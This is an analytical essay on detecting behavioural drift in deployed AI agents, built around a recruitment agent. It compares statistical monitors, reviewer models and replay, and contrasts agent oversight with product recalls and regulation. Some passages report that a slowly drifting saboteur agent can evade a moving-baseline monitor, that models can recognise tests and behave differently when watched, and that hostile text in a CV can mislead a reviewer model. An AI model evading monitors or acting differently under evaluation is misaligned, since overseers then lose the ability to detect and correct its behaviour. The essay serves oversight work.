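$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if the case is a wrongful rejection,} \\[2mm] \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p_0$ is the baseline rate, 1%, and $p_1$ is the rate the employer wants to catch, 2%. Each wrongful rejection adds 0.69 and every other case subtracts about 0.01, so it takes about 68 other cases to cancel one wrongful rejection. Because the chart never falls below zero, a long run of good decisions can't push it so low that it delays a later alarm.

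Suppose the employer sets the alarm at 4. Six wrongful rejections in quick succession would trigger it, but six spread evenly over 500 cases would not. An unchanged agent would cause a false alarm about once in 20,000 cases, or every ten months. If the rate of wrongful rejections doubles, the alarm comes after a little over 800 cases on average, or about twelve days. By then the agent will have wrongly rejected about 17 people.

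The chart is faster than the two-sample test partly because it treats the baseline rate as known. An employer that estimated a 1% rate from 2,300 cases could easily have a true rate of 1.3%, and false alarms would then come roughly every two months.

These calculations also assume that cases are independent, which is doubtful when one memory entry affects many of them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) sets out a related test that limits false alarms without this assumption, provided that the chance of a bad event never exceeds the reference rate. The test also spreads its weight over many possible higher rates, so the employer doesn't have to guess how bad the change will be.

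Deciding which rejections were wrongful is a harder practical problem. After day 90 no recruiter reads the rejections, and a rejected candidate never gets the chance to show they could do the job well. The employer could send a random tenth of cases to a reviewer, but at 200 cases a month the chart would take four months to detect a doubling in wrongful rejections.

Published results are less encouraging than the formula. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several detectors, including CUSUM, on models whose reasoning worsened as conversations grew longer. In one experiment, with false alarms limited to 5%, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes. In another, most measures detected no more than 11% of the changes within 33 turns. One monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 because it was still establishing its baseline, but the first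 planned change came at turn 34. These were short streams with gradual changes, so detectors might do better on a recruitment agent with thousands of cases.

### Should the baseline move?

Some changes are desirable, and a chart with a fixed baseline will keep raising alarms about them. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that shared answers to 50 questions and stored them in memory. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly flagged this learning. Comparing each step with the previous 200 instead removed most of these alarms.

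They then turned one agent into a saboteur that eventually gave a meaningless reply 75% of the time. The chart with the moving baseline detected the change when it happened over 10 steps, but over 800 steps the baseline moved with it and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents became less accurate. Helm and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a slow enough saboteur can always evade this kind of chart. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. They conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

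A bias that built up slowly in the recruitment agent's memory, or a series of small updates, could go undetected against a moving baseline in the same way. The employer should therefore keep the day 0 baseline and let a person decide when to replace it. This will cause more false alarms, but each one only requires a review.

### Twenty measures and a combined index

An employer would probably also track measures such as interviews, document requests, email length and differences between groups. If it tests 20 measures every week at the 5% level and none has really changed, it should expect $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ false alarm a week. If the measures are independent, there will be at least one false alarm in about 64% of weeks. After a few months, staff may stop investigating alarms.

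Bhardwaj recommends the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with $0.05/20 = 0.25\%$, the next smallest with $0.05/19$, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week below 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the strictest threshold would take about 4,400 cases per version instead of 2,300.

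Another approach is to combine the measures into a single number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 components, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar{C} + 0.25\,\bar{T} + 0.25\,\bar{I} + 0.20\,\bar{B}.$$

Each letter stands for the average of three components. $\bar{C}$ covers the consistency of responses, $\bar{T}$ covers tool use, $\bar{I}$ covers coordination between agents, and $\bar{B}$ covers output length, types of error and how often people intervene. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index covers windows of 50 interactions, and Rath counts it as drift when the index falls below 0.75 in three windows in a row.

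He reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that drifting systems completed 42% fewer tasks. All 847 workflows in the study were simulated, so these figures don't measure how often real agents drift. This is clear from the paper's abstract and methods, but its limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which could mislead a reader who starts there.

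The index would also work poorly for the recruitment agent. At a wrongful-rejection rate of 1%, there is an 82% chance that the 20 baseline interactions contain no wrongful rejections. The frequency of human intervention makes up only a fifteenth of the index, so even if this component fell from 1 to 0, the index would drop by less than 0.07. After day 90, recruiters no longer overrule rejections, so the lack of interventions could be mistaken for good behaviour.

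### Review of transcripts by a second model

A second language model can read far more cases than people can. It receives written criteria for a wrongful rejection and the record of each case, including the CV, the job description and the agent's actions. It flags suspicious cases for a person to check.

Suppose the reviewing model catches 90% of wrongful rejections and wrongly flags 5% of other cases. The table shows what happens in a month with 2,000 applications.

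| | 1% wrongful | 2% wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, flagged | 18 | 36 |
| Other cases wrongly flagged | 99 | 98 |
| Total alerts | 117 | 134 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 27% |

At the 1% rate, only about 15% of the alerts are correct, because good decisions far outnumber bad ones. The reviewer is still useful, since people need to read only 117 cases instead of 2,000 and miss only two wrongful rejections. To detect drift, the employer should count the wrongful rejections that a person has confirmed rather than all alerts, because the number of alerts rises by only 15% when wrongful rejections double.

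If nobody checks the alerts, the employer can still estimate the true rate. Let $q$ be the share of cases flagged, $s$ the share of wrongful rejections that the reviewer catches and $f$ the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With 117 alerts, $q = 5.85\%$ and the estimate is 1%, which is correct. But if an update to the reviewing model raises $f$ from 5% to 6% unnoticed, the estimate becomes 2.2%. The employer would then conclude that its recruitment agent had become twice as bad, when only the reviewer had changed. The reviewer therefore needs its own fixed version and regular tests on cases with known answers.

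Real reviewers may be much worse than this one. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a model that judged agents' actions caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing it three steps at a time raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. With the lower pair of rates and 1% wrongful rejections, only about one alert in 70 would be right. The paper was promoting a different kind of monitor, and a newer model with detailed criteria might do better. Bühler and colleagues also mention the risk that hostile text in a tool's output misleads the model reviewing it. A CV could contain such text.

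### Finding the cause by replay

Once the employer is confident that the agent has changed, it still needs to know why. With the saved snapshots and logs, it can run recorded cases again in a safe copy of the environment:

1. Run the cases in the current configuration, to confirm that the problem appears in the copy.
2. Restore one component, such as the memory, to its day 0 state and leave everything else as it is.
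3. Run the same cases again and compare the rates.
4. Repeat this for each component that changed, and then for combinations.

Combinations matter because two components can cause a problem together that neither causes alone. Suppose the agent uses email to ask applicants about gaps in their employment history, and its memory wrongly records that recruiters dislike career breaks. Without email it seldom learns about the gaps, and without the memory it doesn't hold them against anyone. Replay might give these invented results:

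| Configuration | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|
| Neither email nor memory | 1.0% |
| Email only | 1.0% |
| Memory only | 1.2% |
| Email and memory | 2.0% |

Removing email from the current agent lowers the rate by 0.8 percentage points, and removing the memory lowers it by 1.0. These effects add up to 1.8 points, although the rate rose by only 1.0 in total. An employer that instead added each component separately to the day 0 agent would find effects of 0 and 0.2, and could wrongly conclude that neither mattered much. The part that exists only when both are present, the interaction, is

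$$2.0 - 1.0 - 1.2 + 1.0 = 0.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a simple difference, because the errors of four estimates add up. At 5% significance and 80% power, this interaction would need about 6,300 runs per configuration, or about 25,000 across all four. With five components that can each be old or new, there are $2^5 = 32$ configurations.

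Replaying only the cases that went wrong saves money but can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the agent rejects a certain good applicant in 30% of runs, and the employer replays the case because it ended in rejection. The agent will probably make the right decision the next time, even if nothing has changed. If the employer restores the old memory before replaying the case, the newer memory will appear to have caused the rejection. The employer should replay the same cases as often in the current configuration as in the restored one, and compare the results.

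Tools make replay harder too. If the restored agent sends the database a query that the original agent never sent, the log contains no response, and the employer has to simulate one. Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 break-ins avoided part of this problem because they started partway through recorded runs.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a related method on a much larger scale. It uses past ChatGPT conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release, and draws on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without seeing the outcomes. They also worked on simulating tools for agents. They wanted to forecast how a new model would behave, whereas the employer would keep the same model and change its memory or tools.

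### What if the agent recognises the test?

Tests are a poor guide to live work if an agent can tell the two apart and acts differently in each. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests (413 transcripts) or real use (333). Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The models may have relied partly on writing style, since 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had produced them.

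Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, which is different from measuring whether they act on that recognition. They note that an agent could behave better because somebody is testing it, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences. The Anthropic break-ins may be an example of an agent behaving worse for that reason.

Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not enough to tell whether it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity in each of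 six models differed between test prompts and real ones, though this doesn't show that the models use the difference to decide what to do.

The main danger in detecting drift is that an agent's live behaviour changes while its test behaviour stays the same. An agent that recognises a test can also appear to have drifted when it hasn't. From day 60, the recruitment agent has long memories of real recruiters but none of the invented recruiter in the test. If this makes the test easier to spot, the agent may act differently in the test even though its live behaviour hasn't changed.

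More realistic tests help. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest company can't detect the audit and send it to a better model. Such prompts could also make a test less obvious to an agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that some suspicion is harmless if the test contains the same mix of tasks as real use, because the model would be equally suspicious of those tasks there. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developers' safety tests as in live traffic, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

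Monitoring live work answers much of the objection, because the employer observes the behaviour it cares about. Even if the agent behaves well only because it suspects someone is watching, applicants benefit as long as the monitoring continues. But live monitoring detects a problem only after it has harmed people, and it can't show how the agent would handle a situation that hasn't come up yet.

The employer can combine the two by giving each live application to both the current agent and a copy in its day 0 configuration, whose output it uses only for comparison. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* describes a procedure of this kind, in which a baseline model and the current one answer the same stream of prompts. Both agents receive the same real applications, so a change in the mix of applicants or unrealistic tests can't explain a difference in their output.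 This roughly doubles the running cost, and the copy must not be able to send email. The method also works only if the old model version and tools are still available.

### Rare acts and an already faulty baseline

All these methods work badly for severe acts that happen very rarely, such as sending one candidate's medical documents to everyone on the shortlist. If the agent never does this in 3,000 test runs, the provider can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%, since

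$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

At 24,000 applications a year, a rate just below that limit would still mean about 24 such emails. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would take roughly 235,000 runs per version. For acts like these, removing the permission or requiring approval for any email with an attachment makes more sense than waiting for a statistical signal.

Comparisons with a baseline also can't reveal a fault already in the baseline. If the agent treated career breaks unfairly on day 0 and still does so on day 90, the two-sample test and the chart will both show no change. The same problem arises if performance starts to decline while the employer is still recording the baseline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, performance began to fall at the first turn, so the monitors' baseline already included part of the decline.

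To find such faults, the provider needs a standard that doesn't come from the agent's past behaviour. It could ask experts to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's decisions. It could also write pairs of CVs identical except for a career break and count how often the agent rejects only the one with the break. The CV pairs could reveal the bias on day 0, but only for the characteristics the provider thinks to vary.

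## Where does the comparison with physical products fail?

The monitoring plan, the incident report and the recall all come from the regulation of physical products. These methods work best when units of a product are alike and have a clear purpose, when somebody can measure how much people use them, and when the harm they do is visible. It also helps if a fault stays in one place and a repair removes it. Agents often don't meet these conditions, but many physical products don't fully meet them either.

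### Units that are not alike

A manufacturer can test a sample of infusion pumps and assume that other pumps of that model work the same way. It can also combine reports from every hospital, because they concern the same device. But two employers that buy the same recruitment agent may connect different email services, set different approval rules and build up different memories, so test results and incident reports from one may not apply to the other.

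Suppose 100 employers of equal size use the agent, and a bad memory at one of them raises its rate of wrongful rejections from 1% to 10%. The combined rate becomes

$$\frac{99 \times 1\% + 1 \times 10\%}{100} = 1.09\%.$$

With enough reviewed cases, the provider could detect this rise, but it would look trivial even though the one employer would be wrongly rejecting 200 people a month instead of 20.

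Physical products vary too. Car owners fit different tyres or change the engine software. Many infusion pumps contain a "drug library" of dose limits that each hospital sets, so a wrong limit can make a pump model dangerous in only one hospital. Investigators can group incidents by library version, much as a provider can group an agent's results by the fingerprint of its configuration.

Grouping works well for tools and permissions, which have a limited number of settings. It fails for free-text memory, because the agent's memory is different for every recruiter and each group would contain one person. A provider can avoid much of this problem by offering a few fixed configurations and limiting memory to a few fields. This would make its agents more like pumps, but somewhat less useful.

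### A purpose that grows with the tools

Device law and the AI Act both classify a product by its maker's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules for an agent depend on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. A customer service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds is normally not high-risk. It becomes high-risk if a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions, which may require little more than a new database connection. Gardhouse and colleagues object that a new tool can increase an agent's risk without adding to anyone's legal obligations, since the provider's stated purpose stays the same.

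Medicines have a similar problem because doctors often prescribe them for conditions the regulator never approved them for. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that such prescriptions made up 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in the US, and that 73% of them had little or no scientific support. The EU requires drug companies to report what they know about unapproved uses as well as approved ones. Providers of general agents could do the same by regularly checking what customers use the agents for.

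A doctor who prescribes a medicine outside its approved use takes responsibility for it and normally records the prescription. An office worker who asks a general agent to rank 200 CVs may not realise that this is a sensitive use, and may leave no record outside the agent's logs. An agent can also gain new abilities after deployment, when its tools, memory or permissions change, while a medicine doesn't gain new abilities after it is sold.

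An agent can be hard to test even when its purpose is clear. A pump should deliver a set volume per hour, so its error is easy to measure. Mirto and colleagues point out that agents have goals such as "escalate appropriately", which are incomplete and depend on context. The employer would have to turn this goal into rules it can check, such as requiring the agent to pass a case to a recruiter when the dates in a CV contradict each other.

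### Counting exposure

The best evidence on the safety of driverless cars uses a simple unit, the mile. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Even with miles, a fair comparison takes work. Waymo built the human figure from police records, left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Since about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, it also raised the human figure to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be

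$$1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77 \times 0.68} \approx 74\%.$$

According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million earlier miles. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' rate, while Waymo itself reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both can be right because the two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash.

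Counting miles also helps a regulator interpret a single event. After one Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, the US road-safety regulator concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, 2025).

Agents have no standard unit of use equivalent to the mile. A "task" can mean answering one email or filling a vacancy, and the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Suppose the recruitment agent wrongly rejects 20 of 2,000 applicants a month and makes ten tool calls per application. Its error rate is one wrongful rejection per 1,000 calls. If it makes 15 calls per application after gaining access to email, the rate falls to one per 1,500, although it still wrongly rejects 20 applicants a month. There is also no established figure for how often human recruiters wrongly reject people, so even a good measurement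 of the agent's error rate would have no human baseline.

The problem is manageable for an agent with one job. The recruitment agent's provider can count applications, and the employer could measure its recruiters' error rate by having experts review a sample of their past decisions. A general office agent does many kinds of tasks, so it has no natural equivalent of an application to count.

A measure can also have a good unit and still leave out the failure. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone has no effect on the crash rate. Similarly, a count of complaints per application would miss most wrongful rejections.

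### Harm that is hard to see or trace

A car crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and a police report, but a candidate whom the agent wrongly rejects usually can't tell that the decision was wrong. Even when the harm is visible, its cause may be unclear. Gardhouse and colleagues note that under the AI Act the duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link to the system, which is difficult to establish when the model, a tool and the deployer's settings all contributed.

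Chen and colleagues describe what can happen when investigators blame the wrong component. In one study they cite, harmful entries in a shared memory made the model seem badly aligned. A company that makes this mistake may retrain the model or tighten the filter on its answers but leave the memory unchanged, so the problem recurs.

Product regulators have a good reply to this objection, because some of the worst harms from medicines were also impossible to identify in individual patients. Heart attacks are common in older people, so no doctor could have said which ones the painkiller rofecoxib caused. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial in which patients on the drug had roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as patients on a placebo. Regulators detect such harms by comparing groups, and an employer can do the same with applicants.

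With good logs, agents are easier to investigate than medicines in one way. The provider can run the agent on the same CV with and without the memory as often as it likes, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice, once with the drug and once without.

### One update, many agents

A software change can reach every unit of a product within days, whereas a crack in one pump's casing doesn't spread to other pumps. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect introduced by a software update. Waymo's cars had features to keep them from holding up buses, which worked acceptably until August 2025, when the company updated another part of the system and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing. All 3,067 cars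 with the updated software had the defect.

Physical products can share faults too. US regulators oversaw the recall of about 67 million airbag inflators that one supplier, Takata, had made for many car brands. But those inflators deteriorated over years at different speeds, so early failures gave some warning of later ones. An update can change thousands of agents on the same day. It may also affect them differently. The change of default described earlier, for instance, would not have affected an agent that always specifies whether a new GitHub project should be private.

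On the other hand, a shared fault produces a lot of evidence quickly. With the cumulative-sum chart from the previous section, an employer with 2,000 applicants a month needs about 800 cases, or twelve days, to detect a doubling of wrongful rejections. By then the agent has wrongly rejected about 17 people. If the same update reaches 100 such employers and each monitors only its own agent, about 1,700 people are wrongly rejected before the employers detect the fault. If the employers pooled their data in one chart, they would reach 800 cases in about three hours, with about 17 people wrongly rejected in total. This assumes that someone reviews cases immediately, which is unrealistic, but pooling would still have a large advantage if review were slower.

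### What Waymo's recalls achieved

A traditional recall depends on owners bringing the product back, and many never do. Waymo owns its cars and can change them remotely. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, the company stopped all 3,791 of its driverless cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding.

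Waymo reported four further recalls between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Reported | What the cars did wrong | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software in every car by 17 November, before the recall |
| June 2026 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways | 3,871 | Limits on where the cars could drive, then new software |
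| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| November 2026 | Responded badly to people directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | New software by 6 November, before the recall |

The June figure comes from NHTSA (2026). The November details come from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

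Restricting where the cars could go was faster than repairing their software, and an agent's provider has the same option. Removing the recruitment agent's permission to reject people takes a minute and works whatever caused the fault. Waymo's software repairs were less reliable. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the June recall followed incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area in April and May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Yet Rivers counts eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

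It is harder to tell how well the school bus fix worked. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026, two months after the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The violations did not stop, but the faulty software had been in wide use for about two months and the repaired software for about twelve. Even if the fix had cut monthly violations by 80%, more would have come after it than before, because twelve months at the lower rate would produce as many violations as $12 \times 0.2 = 2.4$ months at the old rate. To find out how much the fix helped, NHTSA would need the number of encounters with school buses in each period.

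### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an agent's old settings, which programmers call a rollback, resembles a recall, but undoes less. Suppose that on day 120 the employer discovers that the recruitment agent's memory has made it reject good applicants with career breaks. It restores the configuration of day 59, with no memory and with a recruiter approving every rejection. The settings are now back to what they were, but several effects of the fault remain:

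- **Completed actions.** The agent has handled about 2,000 applications since day 90. At a wrongful-rejection rate of 2% instead of 1%, about 40 people received a rejection they should not have, roughly 20 of them because of the change. The employer doesn't know who they are without reviewing the rejections, and some have taken other jobs.
- **Notes elsewhere.** If the agent wrote "unstable work history" in the applicant database, the restored agent will read this as an ordinary fact the next time the person applies.
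- **Copies.** A manager may have pasted the agent's summary into a report, or another agent may have saved it.
- **The old memory.** The employer may have only switched it off. If somebody turns it on again later, the entries return.

Chen and colleagues stress that blocking an unsafe action doesn't remove its cause. A filter may stop one bad answer but leave the memory behind it available for the next task. They also explain that repair is harder to prove than failure, because one successful attack is enough to show that an agent is vulnerable. To show that it has repaired the agent, a company must check every place from which the bad information could return. If the agent has shared the information with other agents, the company must also check their copies and anything they derived from those copies.

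As noted earlier, the survey found little evidence on how well such repairs work once an agent resumes learning. A careful employer could still do better than a plain rollback:

1. Remove the permission to reject and save a copy of the memory as evidence.
2. Use the logs to list everything the agent wrote after reading the faulty entries, including notes in other systems.
3. Correct or delete those items, and tell anyone who received copies.
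4. Reopen the affected applications and have a person decide them again.
5. Test the agent on CVs with career breaks, then test it again after it has built up new memories.

The fifth step matters because the conditions that produced the bad memory may still exist. If hurried recruiters keep approving rejections without comment, a new memory could develop the same preference.

Neither recalling a physical product nor rolling back an agent undoes past harm. DePuy's recall of its hip implants left them inside patients, many of whom needed another operation. The clearest difference is that a faulty agent can write errors into other systems, which a faulty implant can't do. If an agent has no memory and can't write to other systems, rolling it back removes the hazard about as well as repairing a faulty brake does, and is quicker.

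### Regulating the product or its surroundings

Gardhouse and colleagues attribute several of these problems to what they call artifact-centric regulation, which attaches duties to a distinct model or system. In their view, an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, so rules about the model or system alone will miss many of them. They are particularly concerned about tool suppliers, which count as neither model providers nor system providers and which the Act reaches mainly through other companies' contracts. They recommend paying more attention to the agent's surroundings and using the law that already governs them, such as contract, tort and financial regulation.

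Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument about medical AI in *The need for a system view*. They proposed that regulators such as the FDA should assess the whole system in which doctors use an AI product, not just the product. A program that recommends a scan may be accurate and still do harm if doctors misunderstand its output or follow it too readily. They acknowledged that this would be hard for an agency used to regulating products. In recruitment, a system view would require assessing the agent together with the recruiters who approve its suggestions. The assessment would show whether the recruiters read the cases, which the agent's settings don't reveal. But each employer would need its own assessment, and the departure of even two recruiters could make it out of date.

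Product law can account for an agent's surroundings better than this critique suggests. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to consider how a product affects other products that people can be expected to use with it. Connected cars and medical software already change after sale, and regulators have adapted. The FDA, for instance, can approve planned changes in advance. Nannini and colleagues similarly hold that the AI Act already covers the risks of agents in principle, because it regulates systems by what they do rather than by their architecture. They concede that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

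Some of the weaknesses also arise because the AI Act leaves out parts of product law that would help with agents, such as the device rules on near misses and on rising numbers of minor events.

So the critique is most convincing for general agents and third-party tools, where no single company controls or sees enough of the system. It is weaker for the recruitment agent, which has a stated purpose, a natural unit of use and a provider that could restrict its configuration.

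An alternative is to attach duties to the developer, as California and New York have done for companies that build the largest models. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that this avoids classifying each agent but leaves out capable agents from smaller companies. The firm that sells the recruitment agent would almost certainly be exempt.

### Medicines, aviation and staff as models

People in other fields monitor things that interact, change or make their own decisions. The table shows how someone using their methods would monitor the recruitment agent.

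| Model | What people do there | What a monitor would do with the agent | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines surveillance | Collect suspected side effects and search for unusual combinations of drug and reaction | Pool records from many employers and look for combinations of tools, memory and permissions with unusually many wrongful rejections | Patients notice many side effects; rejected candidates notice little |
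| Aviation reporting | Analyse data from ordinary flights, collect confidential reports of near misses and investigate accidents independently | Check every run against fixed limits, let recruiters report mistakes without blame and publish the causes of serious failures | It is easier to define a landing that is too fast than a rejection that is unfair |
| Supervision of employees | Begin with close checks, limit a new employee's authority and extend it after good work | Start with approval of every rejection, relax it step by step and return to close checks after a new tool or memory | One supervisor can't read thousands of decisions a month, and all copies of an agent may share a fault |

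Medicines surveillance is the best model for detecting harm caused by combinations. In 2001 Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, after deaths from severe muscle breakdown. The FDA had received reports of 31 such deaths in the US, and 12 of these patients had also taken gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. Investigators could see the pattern because the reports listed the patients' other medicines. Reports on AI agents would hide such patterns if they left out the agents' tools and memory.

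Aviation safety programmes also study events that caused no harm. Airlines with large aircraft in the EU must analyse data from routine flights, so that they notice unstable approaches even when the plane lands safely. In the US, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other staff, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. For the agent, an email addressed to someone not involved in the job application would count as a near miss even if it bounced. Recruiters may be more willing to report that they approved a bad rejection if they aren't penalised for it.

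Supervision of employees is the easiest of the three to adopt, because an employer can do it without anyone else's data. It also links the amount of checking to the agent's authority, which fits day 90. Its main weakness is that it assumes a good record predicts good behaviour. A person who has worked carefully for a year will probably still be careful after receiving a new email account. The experiments described earlier give less reason to expect this of an agent, since a few lines of text or a new memory can change what it does. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being checked.

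The three approaches cover different failures, so a large provider could reasonably use all of them. A small employer would probably have to rely on supervision and whatever its provider pools.

### Continuous visibility for regulators

Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to continuously see how agents behave, instead of receiving occasional reports. They argue that the Act relies largely on reports made before a product reaches the market, which may be accurate at the time but miss what happens later. They understate what providers must do, because Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting data after release. But regulators receive little of that data unless they ask for it or a serious incident occurs.

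The most ambitious version would be a live feed from every high-risk agent. Suppose 1,000 employers each ran the cumulative-sum chart on their recruitment agents and sent every alarm to a regulator. An unchanged agent causes a false alarm about every ten months, so the regulator would receive about 100 false alarms a month even if no agent had changed. At two working days each, investigating them would occupy about ten people full-time, and that covers only one measure for one kind of agent.

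Regulators have few such people. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, whose work ranged from robotics to enforcement. METR, a private organisation that mainly tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities as agents, had 30. Senior technical posts at the AI Office pay the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power to test agents itself.

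A feed would also put CVs, private messages and trade secrets from many companies in one place, which would attract attackers. Companies might respond to the feed by recording less.

A cheaper version would leave the data with providers and employers and give the regulator the right to query it, as the FDA does through Sentinel. The regulator could ask every provider of recruitment agents how rejection rates changed after a particular tool update, and receive totals. Companies would first need a common log format, which doesn't exist yet, and the regulator would have to know what to ask. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest starting modestly, by having the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already submit under the Act. This would cost little but would not fill the gap in what companies submit.

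### Reassessment after specified changes

Another option is a public list of changes after which somebody must assess the agent again. It would replace part of the argument about what counts as a substantial modification. For the recruitment agent, the list might contain:

- a tool that can send information outside the organisation or change records there;
- access to a new kind of sensitive data;
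- a memory that lasts between sessions, or a change in what it may store;
- the removal of a person's approval from a decision that affects someone;
- a new model version.

Such a list would cover all three planned changes in the example, and employers could understand it without a lawyer. Regulators could also update it as evidence accumulates.

The main cost is testing. The comparison priced earlier, which can detect a rise in wrongful rejections from 1% to 2%, would cost $69,000 to $207,000 in 90 days if the employer repeated it after each of the three changes. A smaller comparison that can detect only a rise from 1% to 5% would cost $2,800 to $8,400 each time. The rules could require the smaller comparison after most changes and the larger one only when the agent gains the power to make a decision by itself. Otherwise, employers might put off useful updates, including security fixes.

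A list of triggers would also miss some changes. Waymo's August 2025 release altered how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, and few people would have listed that as a change requiring new tests around school buses. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. The recruitment agent's memory can also become harmful through entries that are each too small to trigger a test. The rules could deal with gradual change by requiring a small test at fixed intervals, such as every three months, or by limiting how far results may move from the first baseline.

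Reassessment would also help little if the tools changed without anyone knowing. Both kinds of testing would be more useful if commercial tool suppliers had to announce changes in advance and keep old versions available for a while. This would cost a large email company little, but it could be a real burden for small suppliers, and some might stop offering tools to agents. Small suppliers would therefore probably need an exemption like the existing one for free and open-source tools.
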